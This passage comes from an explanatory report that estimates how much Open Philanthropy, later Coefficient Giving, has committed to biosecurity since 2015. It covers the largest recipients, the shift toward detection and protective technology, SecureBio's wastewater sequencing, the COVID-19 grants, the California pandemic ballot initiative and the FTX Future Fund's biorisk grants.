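# Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants: totals, recipients and changes since 2015

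## How much has the biosecurity program given?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025, is a grantmaking organization in San Francisco that chooses causes, looks for projects within them and recommends to donors which ones to fund. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

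Good Ventures still supplies most of the money. On the day it was renamed, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

Biosecurity means protecting people against dangerous pathogens, whether they spread naturally, escape from a laboratory or are released deliberately. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, began funding this work in 2015 through its Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness program. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* describes the program's aim as guarding against catastrophic biological risks, "especially ones from advanced technology". Grantees work on affordable respirators, detecting pathogens by sequencing the genetic material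 in a sample, disinfecting shared rooms with ultraviolet light, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who joined the organization in 2019, runs the program as managing director. Since the renaming, the program has been a fund that outside donors can pay into, although in March 2026 the organization named Good Ventures as the fund's only partner.

By early September 2026 the program had probably committed between $425 million and $495 million, well above the $260 million or more listed on its web page. The difference comes from how the organization counts grants, when it publishes them and how often it updates its totals.

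### How a grant becomes a commitment

A grant starts with an investigator, often the program officer for the area, who works out a proposal with a possible grantee. Open Philanthropy said this stage usually took one to three months. The investigator then writes up the case for senior staff, who generally decide within a week or two whether to give "conditional approval". After that, Open Philanthropy formally recommends the grant to a funding partner, which does its own legal checks before paying. Partners made over 99.5% of the more than 3,500 grants that Open Philanthropy had formally recommended, so although a recommendation is not legally a grant, counting recommendations as grants hardly changes the totals.

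A count of what Good Ventures itself paid out would miss part of the program's giving. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, most recommendations went to a donor-advised fund, an account whose donors advise the public charity holding it on where the money should go. The fund was at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and Tuna and Moskovitz were its main contributors. Other grants came directly from Open Philanthropy's own nonprofit, from Good Ventures, or from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a social welfare organization under American tax law.

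In 2023 the median time from the start of formal approval to payment was 25 days for American nonprofits other than universities, 47 days for international grantees and 52 days for universities. Grants that run for several years can cause large swings between years, but these delays are too short to do so. They will only occasionally push a payment into January.

Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support*, for example, records a grant of $4 million over three years, awarded in November 2024 to SecureBio, a group that develops technologies and policy proposals against catastrophic pandemics. If SecureBio spends the money evenly, it has about $1.33 million a year, but a count of commitments by year puts the whole $4 million in 2024.

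Good Ventures dates another large award to the same month, $6.53 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a policy institute. The two grants total $10.53 million, more than a third of the $30 million that the organization reports for biosecurity in all of 2024. If both had been awarded two months later, the 2024 total would have been about $19.5 million and the 2025 total about $75.5 million instead of $65 million, with no change in the work itself. A single year's total is therefore a rather noisy measure of effort in a program of this size, and sums over several years are more reliable.

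### The totals on the website

Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* listed a cumulative total of more than 120 grants and more than $200 million for the program. These figures date back to at least mid-2024, since a July 2024 copy of the Wikipedia article *Open Philanthropy* already gives "over $200 million" for biosecurity, and they were still on the site in November 2025. By 2026 the organization's published totals had risen to more than 140 grants and more than $260 million.

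Neither total seems to be kept up to date. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, saved a copy of the fund's page on March 20, 2026, and it listed the same 140+ grants and $260+ million as the page did in June. The staff list grew from eight people to eleven in that time, so someone had edited the page without changing the totals. By its own figures, the organization was committing almost $20 million a month that year, so an up-to-date total should have risen by tens of millions of dollars between March and June.

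The increase from $200 million to $260 million is also smaller than it should be. The organization reports $65 million for 2025, and at least $11.7 million of the 2024 grants were awarded after July 2024. Together, these come to about $77 million in new commitments between the middle of 2024 and the end of 2025, but the total on the website rose by only about $60 million. Rounding could explain some of the difference, since "$200+ million" may have stood for a somewhat larger sum, and late publication could explain the rest.

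### Does the total include the science grants?

Open Philanthropy also ran a separate line of funding for research relevant to pandemics. Its *Science Supporting Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* reported 16 grants totaling more than $36 million for pathogen detection, countermeasures such as drugs, and basic research on infectious disease. Open Philanthropy's published entries for these grants add up to $36,786,147. Five of the 16, totaling $29.8 million, are labeled with the more general focus area "Scientific Research".

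This $36.8 million can be added to the program's total only if that total doesn't already include it. The older total probably doesn't. Open Philanthropy kept a list of the program's newest grants, which runs from March 2025 back into 2023. A 2024 grant of $3.55 million to KU Leuven, a Belgian university, for research on influenza antivirals is missing from that list but appears on the science list. The two lists do include some similar research. Work at the University of Utah on drugs against henipaviruses, a family of dangerous animal-borne viruses, appears on the science list at $385,000 and on the program's list in 2024 at $427,900. These are two different grants, so adding the lists does not count the money twice.

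It is less clear whether the 2026 figure includes the science grants. A third-party copy of the grants database has 152 biosecurity entries worth $283 million, including all 16 science grants. Without those, 136 entries worth about $246 million remain. The website's figures of 140+ grants and $260+ million fall between these totals. If the organization had included all the science grants, the website would probably list 150+ grants and $280+ million. If it had excluded them, it must have counted at least four program grants, worth about $14 million in total, that are missing from the copy.

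That second possibility is quite plausible, because the copy has gaps. For example, it omits an entry of about $540,000 from December 2021 that Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity Funding for Individuals — Work and Study Support* documents. The program's total in 2026 more likely excludes the science grants than includes them, but the evidence is inconclusive, and the difference is up to $37 million.

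The program's list includes a grant to Global Shield, which lobbies governments on catastrophic risks in general, although Open Philanthropy gives the grant's focus area as AI. The amount is $2.32 million on Open Philanthropy's list but $2.17 million in Good Ventures' records. A second funder may have paid the remaining $150,000, though neither organization explains the difference.

### The annual figures and the missing records

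Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in early September 2026, lists biosecurity funding of $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 up to that point. These are the best numbers available for recent years because they come from the people who approve the grants and do not depend on what has reached the public database. However, the figures are round, and the organization does not define what it counts as biosecurity.

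The public records for 2024 fall well short of $30 million. The reckoning goes as follows.

- Good Ventures dates four of the program's grants to the months from September to November 2024. They come to $11.7 million.
- Six more grants on Open Philanthropy's list belong to 2024, going by their titles or their place in the order, and they come to $6.2 million. Most of this is a single grant of $5.1 million to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.
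- Four small grants, worth about $0.5 million together, could belong either to 2024 or to late 2023.

This gives a total of between $17.9 million and $18.4 million, about three-fifths of what the organization says it gave. Adding the KU Leuven grant from the science line raises the total to at most $21.9 million. Between $8 million and $12 million of the 2024 commitments is missing from these lists.

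The list is only a partial check on the stated 2025 total of $65 million, because it ends in March. It has six grants from the first three months, worth $11.8 million if one includes Global Shield. That leaves about $53 million for the remaining nine months, which is a faster pace than in the first quarter but not implausible.

The organization's disclosure rules are part of the explanation. Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that it will list the "vast majority" of each fund's grants, typically within a few months of making them, though it sometimes waits for a grantee to announce the grant first. In rare cases it withholds a grant altogether because publication could endanger a grantee's safety or privacy or make the work much less effective. It does not name the fields in which this happens, but biosecurity is a plausible candidate because much of the work touches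 on weapons and politically sensitive negotiations.

The missing third of the dollars in 2024 does not contradict the promise to publish the vast majority of grants, because the promise concerns the number of grants and a few large unpublished ones could account for the gap. The $30 million may also include contracts, or grants that the biosecurity staff share with another team and the database lists elsewhere.

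The number of grants is also a poor guide because Open Philanthropy groups some of them. Its database lists the 2022 biosecurity scholarships as one entry of $2,426,491, with "Scholarship (Various)" in place of a recipient, and the 2023 scholarships as another of $352,312. The 140+ grants on the website therefore represent a larger number of recipients.

Outside observers have noticed the same gaps. In 2025, Jacco, a contributor to a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others), compiled funding data from several grantmakers. A commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of that year's spending on global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could do lasting harm to humanity as a whole. The estimate is second-hand and covers AI safety as well as biosecurity, so it cannot be used to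 correct the biosecurity totals, but it is consistent with the shortfall in the 2024 biosecurity records.

Jacco responded by raising the figures for 2024 and 2025 to allow for unpublished grants, and warned that they were then no longer comparable with earlier years. Any series that joins database totals up to 2023 with the organization's own figures from 2024 onwards has the same problem, and overstates recent growth unless the database is nearly complete for those earlier years. Jacco's compilation also converts older grants into 2025 dollars, which makes the early totals larger than the sums grantees received. The table below therefore groups 2015 to 2023 together, without adjusting for inflation.

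### An estimate up to September 2026

The stated figures for 2024, 2025 and 2026 add up to $245 million. This is a minimum, because the organization put 2026 at "more than" $150 million. Giving in the nine years before 2024 still has to be estimated.

The low estimate is the $200 million listed on the website in July 2024 minus the most that the organization could have committed in 2024 by then. That is at most $18.3 million, the stated $30 million less the $11.7 million with award dates from September to November. This leaves about $182 million for 2015 to 2023. The estimate is deliberately cautious because it assumes that "$200+ million" meant exactly $200 million and that no science grants need adding.

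The third-party copy of the database is more useful for the high-end estimate. Its $283 million total includes the science line. Subtracting the roughly $33 million in grants from 2024 and early 2025 that appear on Open Philanthropy's own lists leaves about $250 million, or less if the copy also contains grants from later in 2025.

| Period | Commitments | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2023 | about $182–250 million | Low: website total of Open Philanthropy, less possible 2024 grants. High: third-party copy of the database, with science grants, less listed 2024 and 2025 grants |
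| 2024 | $30 million | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $65 million | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026, to early September | more than $150 million | Coefficient Giving |
| Total | about $427–495 million | Sum of the rows above |

The $260 million total on the program's website leaves out roughly $165 million to $235 million. About half of all the money the program has committed dates from January 2024 or later, and about a third from the first eight months of 2026.

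The range depends on two assumptions that could be wrong. The first is that the organization defines biosecurity in about the same way in its annual figures and its database. If the annual figures include, say, AI safety projects with a biological component, the total for the biosecurity program itself is lower. The second is that the database is nearly complete for 2015 to 2023. It is probably missing less from those years than from 2024, because older grants have had more time to be added, but the organization has never committed to publishing every grant. If a tenth of the money from those years were missing, the total would rise by $20 million to $28 million, and the top of the range would pass $520 million.

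## Which organizations received the most, and did the kind of work change?

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research and policy center in Baltimore, has received about $55 million for biosecurity, roughly twice as much as the next-largest recipient. The table gives approximate totals up to 2025 for the seven largest recipients, and their shares of the $283 million in the third-party copy of the grants database.

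| Recipient | Approximate total | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $55 million | 19% | Policy research, advocacy and training |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | $27 million | 10% | Stronger rules against biological weapons, safeguards on DNA synthesis |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | $18 million | 6% | Advocacy for better American biodefense policy |
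| Blueprint Biosecurity | $18 million | 6% | Technologies against pandemics, including grants to other groups |
| Sherlock Biosciences | $18 million | 6% | Diagnostic tests |
| RAND | $17 million | 6% | Policy research |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $12 million | 4% | Fellowships, policy work and general operations |

The four totals of $17 million or $18 million are too close to rank. The seven organizations received almost 60% of the listed money, and the five that work mainly on policy received about 46%.

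Johns Hopkins leads because of a few large grants for its general work. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes a grant of $16 million over three years, the program's largest at the time. In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $20.2 million more, again over three years, for policy research, communications, advocacy and a fellowship called the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative. The next such grant, in 2023, was about half as large, at $10 million over three years. Spread evenly, this support rose from $5.3 million a year to $6.7 million and then fell to $3.3 million.

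Support for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit that works against weapons of mass destruction, did not fall in the same way. The group received $6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, $8 million in 2020 and $7.8 million in 2023, each over three years. The 2023 grant was for safeguarding gene synthesis, strengthening the international regime against biological weapons and building the biosecurity field. Three smaller grants bring the total to $25.5 million. One of them paid for talks between countries and for work on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, according to Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative*.

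The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense holds public meetings, publishes reports and lobbies officials in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense* lists grants to it of $2.97 million in 2020, $1.35 million in 2021, $5.2 million in 2022 and $4.6 million in 2025. The last two grants each cover two years, so the annual rate fell only from $2.6 million to $2.3 million. RAND, a large American policy research institute, received its money in 2023. More than half of the Council on Strategic Risks' total comes from a three-year grant made in November 2024.

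Blueprint Biosecurity is much younger than the policy organizations. Jake Swett founded it in 2023 to work on germicidal light, better protective equipment and vapors that disinfect air, according to Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity*. Open Philanthropy listed just $50,000 for it in 2023 and $900,000 in 2024. That list ends in March 2025, so the other $17 million or so, for general support and regranting, probably came later. Regranting means Blueprint passes some of the money on to other groups, so the funder's records do not show every final recipient. This total is the least certain in the ranking, since Longterm Wiki puts Coefficient Giving's support at only about $1.85 million.

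### Did money move from institutions to technology and talent?

The program is often described as having begun by funding policy institutions and later turned to technology and talent. To help check this, we list 26 awards of at least $1 million in the table below, worth about $174 million together, or three-fifths of the listed total. They include the main awards to the largest recipients and the better-documented technology and talent grants, but not the emergency grants for COVID-19.

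When an award has several purposes, the table counts the full amount under the type that best describes the recipient's work. Johns Hopkins' 2019 grant and the Council on Strategic Risks' 2024 grant count as institutional support, although both pay for fellowships. SecureBio's general support counts as technology, although SecureBio also makes policy proposals.

| Period | Institutional | Technology | Talent | Shares without the largest award |
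|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | $44.1 million (71%) | $18 million (29%) | none counted | 57%, 43%, 0% |
| 2020–2022 | $18.8 million (63%) | $4.6 million (16%) | $6.3 million (21%) | 50%, 21%, 29% |
| 2023–2025 | $51.1 million (62%) | $31.3 million (38%) | none counted | Without RAND: 52%, 48%, 0%. Without Blueprint: 78%, 22%, 0% |

Institutions' share fell from 71% to 62%, a fairly small change. Dollar amounts rose for both institutions and technology, so the program seems to have added technology work more than it replaced policy work.

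Even the small change depends on a few recipients. RAND and Blueprint each received about $17 million in 2023–2025, and the figures are too rough to show which award is larger. Technology makes up almost half of the money in that period without RAND, but less than a quarter without Blueprint, which is below its share in 2015–2019. The early technology share also depends on a single recipient, Sherlock Biosciences.

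Other choices affect the shares less. Classifying the Council on Strategic Risks' grant as talent would lower the institutional share for 2023–2025 to 54%. The table leaves out roughly $4 million in support for the Bipartisan Commission from before 2020, and including it would raise the early institutional share by about two points.

The number of technology grantees is better evidence of a shift than the dollar shares. Sherlock is the only technology grantee in the table before 2020. SecureBio and Columbia University appear in 2020–2022, and five organizations received technology awards of at least $1 million in 2023–2025.

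Several of these grants concern far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that can inactivate germs in the air of occupied rooms. Open Philanthropy gave Columbia $3.2 million over three years for David Brenner's team to test the light against viruses and fungi and measure whether it reduces disease transmission. The table lists this grant under 2020–2022. If it belongs to 2023 instead, technology's share would drop to 5% in the middle period and rise to 40% in the last one.

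A smaller grant of $754,525 went to the University of Pretoria in February 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *University of Pretoria*, the researchers planned to find out how much far-UVC it takes to stop tuberculosis spreading from human patients to guinea pigs. Open Philanthropy also gave $400,000 to Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up research projects, for work on far-UVC, biosurveillance and protective equipment.

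Four organizations received about $7.3 million for work on antiviral drugs, more than the detection project's largest single grant. Exscientia, a drug discovery company, received $2.3 million to look for drugs that act like interferon lambda, one of the body's own antiviral signals. Eradivir received $1 million for an influenza drug. The rest went to KU Leuven for influenza antivirals and to the University of Utah, in 2024, for work on henipaviruses.

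Open Philanthropy began funding talent in 2016, when it first supported the Emerging Leaders fellowship, contrary to the common account that talent was a late addition. Its grants specifically for talent peaked in 2022, when it gave Johns Hopkins $3.9 million for its doctoral program, including scholarships, and spent another $2.4 million on its own biosecurity scholarships.

The listed grants for 2023 total only about $1 million: $352,312 for scholarships, $286,000 for a policy fellowship at the University of Maryland, and $381,220 to Johns Hopkins for early-career professionals in health security. Fellowships funded within larger grants, such as the one to the Council on Strategic Risks, make up for some of the decline, but the records do not show how much.

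### The strategy behind the technology grants

In January 2022 the head of the program and a co-author published a list of projects that they thought could each reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by more than 1%. This is a relative reduction: if the risk over the next century were 1%, a project would have to lower it by at least 0.01 percentage points. Snyder-Beattie and Alley, in *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, proposed work in six areas:

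- an early detection center
- protective equipment for extreme events
- medical countermeasures
- a stronger Biological Weapons Convention
- sterilization technology
- refuges that would keep some people in permanent quarantine

Much of the list focuses on defenses that work even when no one knows which pathogen is coming. A vaccine usually has to match its target, and an attacker may be able to alter a pathogen to escape it. Physical barriers are much harder to engineer around, and governments can stockpile them. Research on barriers also has little potential for misuse, whereas some vaccine platforms could speed up the engineering of viruses.

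For this reason Snyder-Beattie and Alley were not yet ready to recommend medical countermeasures as a general area for large projects. The antiviral grants of the next two years are in some tension with that position, though a few million dollars for selected drugs is far from a large-scale project. The program's giving was broader than its best-known strategy document suggests.

Readers of the list disagreed about how new it was. One commenter with a year and a half in the field thought the focus on purely defensive projects was recent. Another replied that many of the ideas had appeared in earlier work, including a decade of reports from the Center for Health Security. If so, some of the technology program came from research by the center, which had received the most money.

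The program's later plan is narrower and includes budgets. *The Four Pillars*, published in October 2025, starts from the premise that any pathogen has to enter a body to cause harm and has to spread widely to cause a catastrophe, which makes it detectable. It then names four defenses: personal protective equipment, "biohardening" (making buildings resistant to pathogens), early detection, and medical countermeasures developed quickly once a threat is known. The first three are meant to keep people alive and essential services running while scientists work on the fourth.

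The plan favors elastomeric respirators for protective equipment. These reusable, rubber-like masks with replaceable filters typically cost less than $50, last more than ten years in storage and let through less than 1% of particles. If two people both wear masks that filter exhaled as well as inhaled air, the reductions multiply, so a hundredfold cut at each end gives a ten-thousandfold cut overall. The plan cites estimates that 12 million to 45 million Americans would need protection to keep power, water and hospitals going.

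The target is 30 million respirators for less than $500 million by the end of 2027. That is under $17 each, about a third of the $50 price used elsewhere in the plan, so the budget depends on prices falling. Some overseas manufacturers already claim to make such masks for less than $5.

Biohardening would use filters, far-UVC or disinfecting vapors to make ordinary buildings safe. The plan's proposed budget for this is $5 million to $10 million a year, to develop instructions that untrained people could follow within two weeks. Detection would cost up to about $100 million a year and aim to identify any new pathogen at least a month before most people have caught it. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so the system would have to detect a pathogen when roughly 0.1% of people have had it.

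In their 2022 list, Snyder-Beattie and Alley imagined protective suits good enough for the American government to buy 100 million, and refuges costing perhaps $100 million to $300 million each. The newer plan replaces these with cheap masks and improvements to existing buildings, which could protect far more people. Because the plan is a backup for when prevention fails, it leaves out the Biological Weapons Convention.

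The program still includes policy work, though. *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*, by a member of Snyder-Beattie's team, calls for people to work on policy and field-building as well as stockpiles and improvised cleanrooms.

The claims for the plan are also much bolder. Snyder-Beattie's team thinks it could cut the risk of the worst biological catastrophes by at least half, according to interviewer Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. That depends on people wearing respirators properly and having clean places to eat and sleep, which are demanding assumptions.

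Both would be harder in an outbreak of mirror bacteria, which might persist in soil and dust. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of normal life. *The Four Pillars* says a hundredfold reduction might not be enough for people working outdoors during such an outbreak.

### SecureBio's detection project

Detection has moved further from proposal to working system than any other part of the strategy. The detection project began in 2021 as the Nucleic Acid Observatory in Kevin Esvelt's Sculpting Evolution group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then became a collaboration with SecureBio, and later moved there entirely. In 2023 Open Philanthropy funded early-warning work led by Jeff Kaufman, a former Google engineer. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio Biosecurity Research* gives the amount as $340,000, but a later list gives $570,000,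 so Open Philanthropy probably increased the grant.

The main worry is a "stealth" pathogen, something like a faster-spreading HIV that infects much of the world before anyone becomes seriously ill. Ordinary tests target known genetic sequences and could miss it. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, and software searches the results for anything suspicious.

Wastewater is attractive because one sample covers a large population, but each virus contributes only a tiny fraction of the genetic material in the sample, so the project has to read a very large number of fragments. This became affordable when the price of sequencing fell below $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of what the Nucleic Acid Observatory had estimated two years earlier.

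Open Philanthropy's February 2025 grant of $3.43 million included $3.03 million to increase wastewater sequencing to three large runs a week, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025). Another $350,000 was for better methods and other ways of detecting pathogens, and $50,000 was a reserve in case the team found something alarming. In the first three months of 2025, the project sequenced 270 billion read pairs from 13 sewer systems, more than in all previous years combined.

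SecureBio now works with university laboratories in a coalition called CASPER. According to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026), the coalition's first large data release covers 1,206 samples from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025, or fewer than two a day. Snyder-Beattie and Alley had suggested taking 100 samples a day from travelers, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a single wastewater sample can represent hundreds of thousands of people.

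SecureBio still studies samples from travelers. It worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the company Ginkgo to compare waste from airplane toilets with city wastewater, and found that human viruses made up a much larger share of the airplane samples. The team also collects nasal swabs in Boston. It collected swabs from 728 people in the first quarter of 2025 and had more than 16,000 in total by March 2026.

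SecureBio (2026) reported that the system had detected measles 21 times by March 2026, and that the first detection came from a single case in a sewer system serving over a million people. Lungfish (2026), a wastewater sequencing group, found measles in two states before anyone had reported a case to the health authorities there.

One infection in a million is far below the 0.1% threshold in *The Four Pillars*. However, a few successful detections aren't enough to calculate a detection rate. SecureBio points out that it would also need to know how many cases its sites missed.

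Speed is another limit. In March 2026 the coalition reported a measles detection seven days after collecting the sample, its fastest yet. If infections double every three days, an outbreak grows about fivefold in seven days. SecureBio sees a way to cut the delay to five days and, with much more investment, to three, when the outbreak would only have doubled. It is raising money for this.

Showing that the system can find an engineered pathogen is harder. SecureBio's software looks for viral genetic material joined to material that doesn't belong to that virus. In early 2025 it flagged a cluster of fragments that combined cytomegalovirus, a common human virus, with a synthetic sequence. The team concluded that this was most likely laboratory waste from vaccine research. The software had therefore detected real engineered material in sewage, but from a virus that scientists already know well.

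A new pathogen with no close relative in the databases would be a tougher test. The team has been developing a method for such cases that looks for any short sequence becoming more common, without comparing it to known viruses. The team said in 2025 that it wanted to test its system by adding artificial sequences to the data, and later by using engineered viral particles.

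## What changed after COVID-19 and after the FTX Future Fund collapsed?

In January 2019, a year before COVID-19 appeared, Open Philanthropy recommended up to $17.5 million over five years, plus a separate investment, for a new company called Sherlock Biosciences, according to Open Philanthropy's *Sherlock Biosciences*. The aim was to develop a quick, cheap test that could detect any human virus in a patient's sample, including unfamiliar ones.

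*Explaining Our Bet on Sherlock Biosciences' Innovations in Viral Diagnostics* (Youngs and Somerville, 2019) justified the award with a case from South Korea. In 2015 a traveler brought MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease, to Seoul, and identifying it took two weeks. The authorities quarantined around 17,000 people, and more than 30 died. Companies had little reason to solve the problem on their own. Of 14 Ebola tests approved during one epidemic, only two were available for the next. The grant therefore came with a budget and milestones for the virus test, while the investment supported the company in general.

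Sixteen months later, on May 7, 2020, Sherlock Biosciences (2020) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given its COVID-19 test kit emergency authorization. The kit used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that can also recognize a chosen genetic sequence, and gave a result in about an hour. It was the first use of CRISPR that the FDA had authorized.

The kit was much narrower than the test Open Philanthropy had hoped for. It tested for a single virus and, according to the FDA document, was for trained laboratory staff, whereas Youngs and Somerville had imagined a paper strip for field clinics or homes. That September, Integrated DNA Technologies agreed to supply components for large-scale manufacturing, according to CAP TODAY's *IDT expands coronavirus line, partners with Sherlock* (2020). MassBio reported that Open Philanthropy also extended its support so that Sherlock could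 develop a COVID-19 test that needed no instruments.

Open Philanthropy later invested another $1.5 million in Sherlock, which by then was running a clinical trial of over-the-counter tests for sexually transmitted infections. Demand for these tests is steady between epidemics, so the change of product is consistent with the market problem that Youngs and Somerville had described.

### The pandemic grants

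Open Philanthropy's main grants and investments in response to COVID-19 come to about $25 million.

| Recipient or project | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Californians Against Pandemics | $11.1 million | Ballot initiative on pandemic detection |
| Icosavax | $6.5 million | Vaccine development |
| Trial in Nigeria | $2.9 million | Testing smaller vaccine doses |
| Binx | $2 million | Testing outside central laboratories |
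| University of California, Berkeley | $1.3 million | Survey of infections |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | $500,000 | Advice and advocacy |
| Center for Global Development | $250,000 | Guidelines for local responses |
| Good Judgment | $75,500 | Forecasting |

The Icosavax investment dates from August 2020, according to Open Philanthropy's *Icosavax*. The company was making a vaccine from virus-like particles, which resemble a virus but cannot reproduce. Open Philanthropy thought the vaccine might protect people with weak immune responses better than competing vaccines, and that the same technology might work against other viruses with pandemic potential. One of the founders was David Baker, whose protein design research Open Philanthropy had already supported with an $11 million grant.

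In June 2021, Icosavax announced that the first volunteers had received its COVID-19 vaccine in a trial funded by the Gates Foundation (Icosavax, 2021). Other COVID-19 vaccines had been in use for about six months, so the case for the investment depended increasingly on protection against future viruses.

Binx already had a platform for testing patients where they receive care. Open Philanthropy paid it to add Sherlock's COVID-19 test and seek emergency authorization for the combination. Researchers at Berkeley planned to follow a large, representative sample of people in the San Francisco Bay Area to estimate how many had caught the virus, including those without symptoms, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley*. The Nigerian trial addressed vaccine shortages. If smaller doses protected people well enough, the same supply would go further.

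The smaller policy grants addressed more immediate needs. Open Philanthropy gave the Nuclear Threat Initiative a grant to spend on COVID Local, an online tool for local officials, or on advocacy for poorer countries. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists the grants for guidelines and forecasting.

### The California ballot initiative

Open Philanthropy recommended the largest of its pandemic grants, $11.1 million over two years, for a campaign to raise California's tax on personal income above $5 million by 0.75% for a decade. Half the revenue would have gone to a new institute funding research on detecting and preventing pandemics, and the rest to public health programs and school buildings.

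Legislative analysts expected the tax to raise $500 million to $1.5 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What’s the fate of California’s pandemic preparedness ballot measure* (2023). Even at the low estimate, the institute would have received $250 million a year, at least as much as the biosecurity program committed in its first nine years combined.

The campaign's other main backer was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His hedge fund, Alameda Research, sent $12 million to Guarding Against Pandemics, a nonprofit run by his younger brother, which passed the same amount to the campaign. The Los Angeles Times reports that Open Philanthropy's political arm contributed $10 million. Ballotpedia (2022) listed only $6.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund that July, so the exact split is unclear.

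The organizers collected about a million signatures but deliberately submitted them on July 1, 2022, one day too late for that year's election. Inflation had made voters nervous about the economy, according to KFF Health News' *California’s Public Health Tax Is Dead for the Year*. The delay moved the vote to November 2024. By November 2023, the campaign had $78.56 left.

The proponents withdrew the initiative in June 2024 (California Secretary of State, *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Provide Funding for Pandemic Detection and Prevention*, 2024). In return, the state agreed to move an existing precision medicine program into its health agency and extend it to pandemic prevention. The state's announcement gave no budget for the extra work (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *California to focus on pandemic preparedness and prevention through precision medicine research*, 2024). The two backers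 had spent roughly $22 million on the initiative and did not get a new tax.

### Did the pandemic raise spending?

Open Philanthropy said COVID-19 had "strengthened our resolve" to prevent anything worse, but its commitments did not clearly rise. The table below combines the large awards counted in the previous section with the pandemic grants listed above.

| Period | Listed commitments | Average per year |
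|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | at least $60 million | $20 million |
| 2020–2022 | about $54 million | $18 million |
| 2023–2025 | about $82 million | $27 million |

Much of the money in the first row comes from Open Philanthropy's 2019 awards to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Sherlock, which totaled $37.7 million and predated the pandemic.

The Johns Hopkins award mostly paid for work after 2019. Counting it in the 2020–2022 total would raise that total to about $74 million and leave about $40 million before 2020. Grantees therefore probably had more to spend during the pandemic, but largely because of a decision Open Philanthropy had already made.

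Open Philanthropy's total giving was also steady. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive, reported over $200 million in grants for 2020, in line with the plan, and expected over $200 million again in 2021. The major biosecurity grants he listed for 2020 went mostly to familiar policy organizations.

At least $9.8 million of the pandemic money went through the science team, so it hardly shows in the biosecurity program's own figures. The pandemic appears to have prompted a temporary response, partly built on existing science projects, and one expensive campaign. The program's giving did not rise sharply until 2025, too late for the pandemic alone to be a convincing explanation.

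### The FTX Future Fund's biosecurity grants

The FTX Future Fund launched publicly in late February 2022 to pay for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. It was part of the FTX Foundation, which Bankman-Fried largely financed, according to the fund. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June, after about four months. Thirty of these, worth $30 million, were for "Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe". That is as much as Open Philanthropy gave to biosecurity in all of 2024, although the category also covers recovery from other disasters.

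Most of that money, about $18 million, went to three awards chosen by the fund's own staff, including a $10 million investment in HelixNano for early trials of a COVID-19 vaccine against many variants. An open call for applications produced 16 more awards, worth $12 million. Outside experts to whom the fund had given budgets made another 11, worth about $1 million. Beckstead and colleagues also expected to make about $25 million in further grants soon, but did not say how much was for biosecurity.

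The two funders had several grantees in common:

- SecureBio received $1.2 million from the Future Fund to hire staff for work on DNA synthesis screening, early warning and protective equipment.
- The Council on Strategic Risks received a Future Fund grant for strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million over two years for biosecurity policy and fellowships.
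- The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security benefited indirectly, because the Future Fund gave a recent law graduate, Braden Leach, $175,000 to work there.

The California campaign also drew on both fortunes, but Bankman-Fried's share came through Alameda.

Estimates of the Future Fund's final size differ. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) reports over $190 million in donations, while Longterm Wiki reports about $160 million in commitments. If biorisk kept its June share of 23%, it received between $36 million and $43 million. This estimate is rough because one vaccine investment made up a third of the June figure. Some grantees also never received all the money the fund had promised.

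### The pause and the higher bar

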